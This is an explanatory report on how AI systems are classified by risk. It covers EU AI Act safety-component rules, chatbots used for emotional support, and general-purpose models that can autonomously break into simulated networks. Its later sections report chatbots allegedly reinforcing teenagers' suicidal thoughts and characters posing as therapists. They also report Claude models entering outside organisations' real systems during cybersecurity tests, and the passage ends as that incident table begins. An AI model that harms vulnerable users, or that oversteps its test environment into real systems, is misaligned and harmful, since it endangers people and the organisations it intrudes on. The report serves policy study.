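The last group contains most AI systems. A chart in European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025) marks it "not regulated". Providers of these systems must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but the Act doesn't require them to look for hazards. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and sorts them by capability.

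### Who decides, and what they must write down

Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to classify a system. The intended purpose is the use the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so the provider has considerable control over the classification.

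The draft guidelines limit that control. If a company presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. A line in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them. For example, a document-analysis tool would be high-risk under the draft if the company selling it forbade its use in hiring but showed it ranking job applicants in advertisements.

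A customer also becomes the provider, and takes on the provider's duties, if it changes a system's purpose from one that is not high-risk to one that is. The original company must then share its documentation and describe known ways the system can fail. Under the amended Article 25, it is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. The exemption applies even if a customer ignores this instruction, and that customer may be the one who most needs the documentation.

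Some systems on the Annex III list can avoid the label. Under Article 6(3), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
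- It performs a preparatory task for one of the listed uses.

According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the Commission's examples of exempt tasks include classifying documents and supplying references to regulations. A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect.

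A provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to authorities that ask for it. The 2026 amendment deleted two items from the registration form, including a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. The public can still see which condition the provider relies on, but authorities have to request the reasoning.

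The duty to document covers only systems on the Annex III list. If a provider decides its system is not on the list, or is not a safety component, Article 6 imposes no equivalent duty, though product law may require other records. The US military's category 5 has a similar weakness, since a system wrongly placed in it also skips the analysis that could correct the label.

### Two tests for a safety component

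The product route depends on the term "safety component". A component of a product or AI system can qualify under either a use-based or an effect-based test. It passes the use-based test if it has a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It passes the effect-based test if its failure or malfunction endangers them, whatever the provider intends.

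The European Commission gives examples of both in its draft guidelines:

| AI system | Stated purpose | Possible effect of a failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near | Preventing injury | The robot hits someone | Yes, by purpose |
| Control of lift doors | Efficient operation | The doors injure someone | Yes, by failure |
| Lane assistance in a car | A better experience for the driver | The car steers into a collision | Yes, by failure |
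| Control of combustion in a gas appliance | Saving energy | Carbon monoxide, fire or explosion | Yes, if the design allows such a failure |
| Heating scheduler | Saving energy | Discomfort or higher bills | No |
| Music recommender in a toy | Choosing music | An unsuitable song | No |

The draft interprets failure broadly to include missed detections, false alarms, late responses, gradual decline in performance, and errors caused by unexpected input. The danger must be realistic in the product concerned, not just theoretically possible.

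An AI system that is a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale. The Commission reads this condition broadly too. Manufacturers of some products, such as certain toys, may skip the outside check if they follow official technical standards, but under the Commission's draft the AI system remains high-risk.

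Some dangerous products still fall outside the high-risk category. Suppose the remote-controlled plug described earlier used AI to decide when to switch appliances on. The AI would probably count as a safety component because it could start a fire. But the plug is radio equipment, and the draft notes that manufacturers of radio equipment may certify its safety themselves, without an outside body or official standards. The plug might still need a third-party assessment for its use of the radio spectrum, but the amended Article 6(1c) excludes products that need one only for reasons unrelated to health and safety. The AI would probably not be high-risk, because the second condition depends on how legislators regulated radio equipment years earlier, not on what the AI could do.

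### What the 2026 amendment changed

Legislators said in the amendment's introduction that the old definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to apply and might apply the high-risk label more widely than the risks justified. Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

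The Future of Life Institute's copy shows that the new definition keeps both tests and adds only an explanation of "safety function", which ties that test to the intended purpose. Two new paragraphs in Article 6 then deal with systems that have some other purpose:

- Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of helping users, improving performance or efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
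- Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

These paragraphs change less than they seem to, given the definition of a safety component. A system used only for convenience has no safety function, so it already failed the definition's first test. Article 6(1b) still makes it a safety component if its failure endangers people, and otherwise the definition never covered it. The main effect is probably to reassure providers of music recommenders and heating schedulers.

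There may be one exception, because the definition mentions danger to property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose a convenience feature's failure could flood an empty building but could not hurt anyone. The definition appears to include the feature, but Article 6(1a) may exclude it and Article 6(1b) may not re-include it. No court has yet decided this question.

In a larger change, the amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, which lists the product laws that matter for Article 6(1). The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts and toys. For products in Section B, such as cars and trains, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the detailed requirements are supposed to come from each sector's own law. The Commission must now write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

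The car software in the Commission's lane assistance example is a safety component and may be high-risk, but the high-risk label alone does not make it subject to the Act's requirements for testing, documentation and oversight.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products. Legislators cited delays in technical standards as one reason. European Parliament Research reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, Articles 6(1a) to 6(1c) start to apply on 2 August 2028.

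If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline for meeting the high-risk requirements, it can keep selling identical units without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption depends on the design staying the same, but a system can also become more dangerous when its surroundings or users change.

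The Act required the Commission to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission released only drafts, on 19 May. The drafts still quote the definition from before the amendment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reviewed the Act's progress on 24 November and did not report a final version. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that adoption has no formal timetable. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

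### AI versions of three earlier failures

Under the Act, a system is AI only if it infers from its input how to produce its output, which none of the software in the earlier accidents did. But a supplier could build an AI version of each, and the Act would treat the three versions quite differently.

Suppose a railway in the EU used an AI program to collect temporary speed restrictions, load them into the signalling computer and show signallers which ones were in force. The supplier might describe this as help for signallers, which would bring it close to Article 6(1a). The program would still be a safety component under the failure test, because a missing restriction could let a train approach a level crossing too fast. The signalling system also needs a third-party assessment, so the program should be high-risk.

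Rail law is in Section B, however, so it would set the detailed requirements. The label might not have helped much on the Cambrian line anyway, because someone would still have had to examine the design closely to find the shared thread.

An AI version of MCAS would also meet the failure test, because an unwanted nose-down command can cause a crash, even though its provider could say that it was meant to make the aircraft handle smoothly. A false sensor reading would probably count as the kind of unexpected input the draft guidelines include. The test also makes no explicit allowance for a pilot's quick reaction, which Boeing's rating depended on.

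Aviation law would then apply. Annex I includes the EU's aviation safety regulation only for unmanned aircraft, so the Act might not formally label an airliner's software high-risk. Instead, aviation regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components, a duty the 2026 amendment extended to more parts of aviation law. The outcome would depend on how they do this and on whether they accept the manufacturer's forecast of how pilots will react.

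Only the third system would escape the failure test in Article 6(1). CrowdStrike's faulty file was data and could not be an AI system on its own, so this example is a hypothetical AI system that writes such files and sends them straight to customers' computers. Ordinary security software is not a product under any of the laws in Annex I, so the test would never apply, however many computers the system could crash.

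Annex III would not cover the AI file-writer either. It lists safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but the Act's introduction excludes those used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission gives the example of AI that monitors a power grid's communication networks for intruders and operates separately from the grid's controls. If a hospital or an airline relied on the file-writer, that would not put it on the list.

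Whether the same security program is high-risk could depend on where a company installs it. Under the draft guidelines, a cybersecurity component inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, can count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people. A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets cybersecurity requirements for software products, but CrowdStrike's outage came from a faulty update, not an attack.

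### Harm without a malfunction

The failure test is the best answer to the complaint that the Act sorts systems only by what providers say about them. The European Commission says that providers have a high degree of control over the intended purpose but less over the result of the failure test, which depends on how the system is built and how it can fail. For example, a provider cannot remove the label from a lift-door controller by describing it as a convenience.

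But the failure test does not cover harm from a component that works as designed. For example, a heating scheduler could lower the temperature at night, as designed, and leave a frail resident dangerously ill from the cold. The draft guidelines do mention that thermostats may need a second look where vulnerable people use them, but only in relation to what happens if the thermostat fails.

Driver assistance raises the same problem. Under the draft, if a car's software misses a lorry, that would count as a malfunction, but harm may also come from correct operation when the software works so well that drivers stop watching the road. The NTSB raised a similar concern after the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida. ISO 21448 covers such hazards for carmakers. The Act requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse, but only for systems already labelled high-risk.

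The European Commission's examples for critical infrastructure include an AI system that warns grid operators of likely outages. The Commission does not consider this system high-risk, partly because it is only one of several precautions and the grid can run without it. That is reasonable for one system, but if every precaution gets a low label because the others exist, nobody has to show that any of them works. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve and the block valve each got a low label because the other existed.

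One of the Commission's examples is a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid. The Commission says a wrong forecast could affect the grid's stability and interrupt the electricity supply, but the system is not labelled high-risk because the link between its output and the harm is indirect. Under effect-based engineering standards, engineers would normally trace the whole chain of effects before classifying the system.

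The two routes also treat maintenance differently. For regulated products, the draft counts detecting worn parts as a safety function if failing to detect them could hurt people. For infrastructure, the Commission gives AI that predicts when maintenance is due as an example of something that is not a safety component, because other safeguards remain. Much the same software could therefore be classed as a safety component in a lift but not in a gas pipeline.

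### Critics and unclear cases

Before the 2026 amendment, Novelli, Casolari, Rotolo and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Risk Assessment* that the Act's categories depend too much on broad fields of application, so regulators may misjudge how large a risk is. They proposed instead assessing how a hazard combines, in particular scenarios, with the people exposed to it, their vulnerability and the available responses. That would be closer to the functional safety method, but it would take more work for each system and might make the result harder to predict.

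The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses without a new law. This helps with uses that regulators have noticed, but a list will always lag behind uses that are new or unreported.

Wachter (2024) criticised the Act in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* for relying too heavily on companies' self-assessments. The Cambrian case gives some support to this concern, although an independent assessor had reviewed that system and missed the fault.

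Companies acting in good faith may also struggle to find the right label. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies use AI, assessed 106 AI systems for *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not clearly classify the remaining 40%. The high-risk share of its sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety.

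The study used the draft Act, before legislators had settled the Article 6(3) exemptions or rewritten the definition of a safety component. Its sample was not meant to represent all AI systems in Europe, so the 40% figure does not estimate today's uncertainty. Some of the unclear cases should now be easier to classify, but anyone repeating the study would still face two overlapping paragraphs in Article 6 and guidelines that are still drafts.

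### South Korea and the US government

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also classifies AI by both use and effect. AI is "high-impact" if it is used in a listed field, such as energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring or lending, and can significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. Companies assess whether their own systems qualify and can ask the science ministry to confirm the result.

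South Korea's test of effects does not require a malfunction, so it could cover a system that causes harm while working as designed. But it only narrows a list of uses in certain fields, whereas the EU's failure test brings in products whose stated purpose is harmless. The AI file-writer for security software could fall outside the South Korean test too, unless regulators treated its use in a hospital or power company as use in one of the listed fields.

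US federal agencies follow a different rule for their own use of AI. In memorandum M-25-21 (2025), the Office of Management and Budget told them to treat AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure. An agency can depart from the presumption only if it documents why.

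Here the user of the system assigns the label, not the seller, and the user is more likely to know how people use it. If a federal agency ran a railway and its staff relied on an AI display to decide whether trains could run, the agency would have to consider what happens when the display is wrong, even if the supplier had sold it as a convenience.

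## General chatbots used for emotional support

People ask general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for help with homework, recipes and computer code, and some also tell them about loneliness or thoughts of suicide. Companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI, play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. With both kinds, much of the hazard comes from what users choose to talk about, which the provider's product description may not mention. Harrison Dupré (2026), a reporter for Futurism, notes that Character.AI's founders thought users should determine their own uses for the service. A regulator who classifies by intended purpose therefore has little basis for classifying it.

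Providers could have foreseen that people would use general chatbots for emotional support. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

### How EU law classifies a chatbot

A general or companion chatbot is not normally high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because emotional support is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include emotion recognition, but only from biometric data such as a face or a voice, so this entry does not cover a chatbot that detects despair in typed words. If a company sold the same chatbot as a treatment for depression, that stated purpose would probably make it a medical device, and it could then be high-risk as a regulated product.

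Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group, explains that the main remaining duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI, no later than their first interaction with it. This notice does little for users who already know the chatbot is AI and confide in it anyway.

The Act also bans AI, whatever its label, that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission says providers of AI agents may need to build in safeguards to comply. However, a chatbot can give a suicidal person a bad answer without manipulating or exploiting anyone. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, say EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act may also apply to companion chatbots, though the EU has no framework specifically for them.

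The European Commission could have changed the classification in its first yearly review of the Act's lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), but it proposed no amendment. *The Commission reviewed its AI list* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Commission marked self-help therapy chatbots for monitoring. Many member states had told the Commission that changes would be premature because the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

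Even if the Commission had been more worried, its power would have been limited. Without a new law, it can add uses only within the list's eight existing areas, none of which obviously covers emotional support. It does not have to review the areas themselves until August 2028.

### From 0.15% to 1.2 million people

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder, a technology news site, put the number of weekly users at roughly 800 million:

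800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. These groups overlap, and the same person may appear in many weeks, so the figures cannot be added together or summed over a year.

The number of people a chatbot harms depends partly on how many people use it. Labelling ChatGPT by its typical use would suggest little danger, since 99.85% of weekly users show no explicit sign of suicidal planning. Suppose a chatbot makes matters worse for 1 in every 1,000 users who do show such signs. The table applies that invented rate to products of different sizes.

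| Weekly users | Users showing signs (0.15%) | Users harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 | About one every seven weeks |
| 10 million | 15,000 | 15 a week |
| 800 million | 1.2 million | 1,200 a week |

The products in the first and last rows pose the same risk to each user, so a label based on that risk would be the same for both. Size also makes errors more correlated. If a company updates its chatbot's model and the new version handles distress worse, the change can reach every user at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file did.

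The 1.2 million figure does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because many people are already suicidal when they start a conversation. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who have had such thoughts. The chatbot may help some of them. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use it.

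OpenAI also warns that its detection produces false positives, which matter a great deal when the thing detected is rare. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 users are planning suicide, and the detector finds 8 of them and misses 2. If it also wrongly flags 7 of the other 9,990, it flags 15 users in 10,000, or 0.15%, and nearly half of those flagged are not planning suicide.

### Tests, surveys and official findings

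OpenAI's own tests show that it could measure bad answers and reduce them. In more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI also decided what counted as a good answer, and clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. But the company did this work without its chatbot being labelled high-risk, and it has since added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models.

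Peer-reviewed studies have found both weaknesses and benefits. In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues reported in *npj Mental Health Research* on 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. About 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the students were describing their own experience and the study had no comparison group, but it is a reason to consider benefits as well as harms.

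Official findings so far are more about companies' conduct than about what caused any death. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner €5 million, partly because the app had no age check although the company said it excluded minors. In the United States, several states investigated Character.AI and identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Some of the service's characters presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors.

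### Character.AI

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in a federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, earlier that year. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots drew him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The law firm Winston & Strawn explains that the judge treated the app as a "product" for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The company had argued that free-speech law protected its chatbots' output, but the judge was "not prepared" to accept that "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. The judge was deciding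 only whether the case could go ahead, not whether the app had caused the death.

No court will decide that question in Garcia's case unless the case is reopened. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several others. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Character.AI had announced a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18 in October 2025.

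Character.ai went bankrupt in October 2026. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named a buyer that would pay over $32 million for the platform and said the buyer was committed to keeping its safety standards. A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. State attorneys general had warned that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a new owner could reverse them. A classification based on how the present owner runs the service could therefore be out of date within weeks of the sale.

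### The Raine case and the state lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. Their lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project announced the suit in *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). If the allegations are right, the same product went from helping with homework to helping plan a suicide without any change in its stated purpose. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the suit also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

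OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its formal answer in November 2025, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and it blamed any harm on misuse, including unintended and unforeseeable use. The use alleged in the suit can fairly be called unintended, but "unforeseeable" is harder to defend. OpenAI describes its safety measurements for suicide and self-harm as "longstanding", so it had foreseen that suicidal people would use ChatGPT, even if it had not foreseen every way the conversation might go.

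In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 such cases, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by July and that the court was still planning how to handle litigation that could last years. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December. More families are blaming ChatGPT, but the number of cases doesn't measure how often they are right.

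On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, after Florida filed a similar suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as false claims of safety. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also object to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, which they say gave parents false reassurance. The suits were still in their first weeks at the start of December.

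According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The company said that ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over, that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they average under 15 minutes a day. These figures describe the typical teenager, but a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it, and a few could spend hours a day on it even if the average is under 15 minutes.

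### California's law and the EU proposal

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, passed in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot mainly by what the system can do. The law covers a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT probably falls within the definition, although OpenAI sells it as a general assistant.

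The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that the proposal defines AI companions and general conversational chatbots separately but gives both the same duties. The distinction therefore has little legal effect compared with whether minors can use the system.

| | SB 243 | KIDS Act proposal |
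|---|---|---|
| What brings a chatbot in | It can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | It is a companion or general chatbot that minors can use |
| Main duties | Follow a protocol on suicide and self-harm, including referral to crisis services; remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to AI | Avoid designs likely to create emotional dependence; assess risks before release |
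| Afterwards | Report yearly on crisis referrals from July 2027; injured users can sue | Monitor risks, except for the smallest companies |

Both create a new category, but a provider can't avoid it just by describing its product as a homework helper. Some duties also depend on what users do. Under SB 243, for example, the referral duty applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, whatever they opened the chatbot for.

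The KIDS Act would be difficult to apply. Dependence can develop over weeks of conversations that each look harmless, so a test before release may miss it. The proposal would also stop a chatbot from reusing what a minor told it earlier, except where safety requires it. Roeingh illustrates the exception with a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening. A chatbot that can't use that information the next day could miss a warning sign. The proposal would not protect adults against dependence.

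### Adding a category after the harm

Defenders of use-based classification can argue that these laws show it working, because legislators learned of a dangerous use, named it and wrote duties to suit it. A high-risk label for every chatbot would have burdened thousands of customer-service tools, and its documentation and data-quality rules would not have required anyone to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line. If legislators had acted before the first cases, they might also have guessed wrongly about which uses would be dangerous.

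This is a good argument for writing specific duties but a weaker one for waiting, because a two-year delay does much more harm when a product has hundreds of millions of users than when it has a few thousand. SB 243 took effect about 22 months after Sewell Setzer's death, and Adam Raine died in between. An earlier law may or may not have saved Raine. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help, a duty to make referrals might have changed little on its own. Correction is even slower in the EU, because the Commission cannot easily add emotional support to the high-risk list and the KIDS Act is only a proposal.

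Legislators could shorten the delay by requiring the largest providers to regularly check what people use their chatbots for and reassess the hazards. OpenAI's figures show that a company can do this. But these checks require analysing private conversations, and keeping those conversations creates another hazard. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), 42 attorneys general opposed a sale that they said would include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Character.AI later said that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to the buyer, but adults' chats would transfer with the platform.

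## General-purpose models that gained hacking ability

A label based on intended purpose can go out of date when people find a new use for a model, as they did when ChatGPT became a confidant. It can also go out of date when a developer improves a model, because the new version may have abilities that its product description doesn't mention. In 2026, for example, several general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and run inside many products, became able to break into simulated company networks without human help.

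### Hacking skill from coding skill

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic shared the model with 11 partner organisations, including CrowdStrike, and more than 40 others so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

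Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, and its security researchers wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model for them. This is plausible, because a programmer who can work out what code does can also find where it goes wrong. But outsiders cannot inspect the training data, and training on ordinary coding tasks may include fixing security flaws.

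The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several companies, took a similar view after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Similar results from two rival companies within weeks are more likely to come from general progress than from special training at one of them.

The developers may not have intended these abilities, but AISI had tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 because it already regarded hacking as a hazard. A tester who relied on the models' stated purposes would have had no reason to test for hacking.

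### Tests on simulated company networks

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. In April, the model did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems.

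AISI then built a harder network, "Zero Energy". *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, unlike the earlier networks, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find. A security company helped build it over five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Runs in which the model succeeded |
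|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished |
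| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and the December results from its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The Zero Energy tests were easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The results show what the models can do, but not how often a member of the public could get them to do it.

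Real attacks had not clearly increased by September, before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

The two Mythos Preview results also show how quickly a label can go out of date. Between the April and May reports, AISI received a newer version of the model, which succeeded twice as often on the first network and completed the second for the first time. A company that builds a product on someone else's model could receive a similar improvement in a routine update, even though the product's stated purpose stayed the same.

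### Sudden jumps and steady progress

Regulators and developers could prepare for new abilities more easily if they could predict them. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The next year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model can improve steadily while its score stays near zero.

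The same thing can happen in a 32-step attack. If a model has the same chance of success at every step and cannot retry, its chance of finishing is the per-step chance raised to the 32nd power.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

A modest improvement in the success rate at each step, from 90% to 98%, turns an attack that almost always fails into one that succeeds about half the time. AISI's April results show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times. Counting steps therefore gives an earlier warning than counting completed attacks. But most of the harm may come only when an attack succeeds, so a jump in completed attacks matters even if the underlying skill rose smoothly.

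Later researchers had some success at predicting new abilities. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth curves, which they could estimate from weaker models. Charlie Snell and colleagues gave weaker models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when stronger models could do the task without that training. In some cases the predictions were accurate for models trained with up to four times as much computation.

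Predicting when models will reach a given level of hacking ability has been harder. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

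The size of the jump also depends on which hacking skill is measured. In an Anthropic study, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working attacks a "step-change". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared about fifteen hacking benchmarks and agreed that this skill had jumped, but found less clear evidence of a jump in finding flaws.

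GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly finish The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run that finished. AISI built the Zero Energy network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

### When test models reached real systems

Developers test a model's hacking ability with the usual safeguards off, in environments meant to be isolated, so that they can see everything it can do. In 2026, some of these environments turned out not to be isolated, and incidents resulted. Because the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, they are not examples of a product labelled low-risk causing harm. But the tests were safe only if the environments were isolated, and nobody had verified this.

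Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model entered the real systems of outside organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed another such run, from January. Together the seven runs made up four incidents:

| Model | What happened | How the model responded to signs that the target was real |
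|---|---|---|
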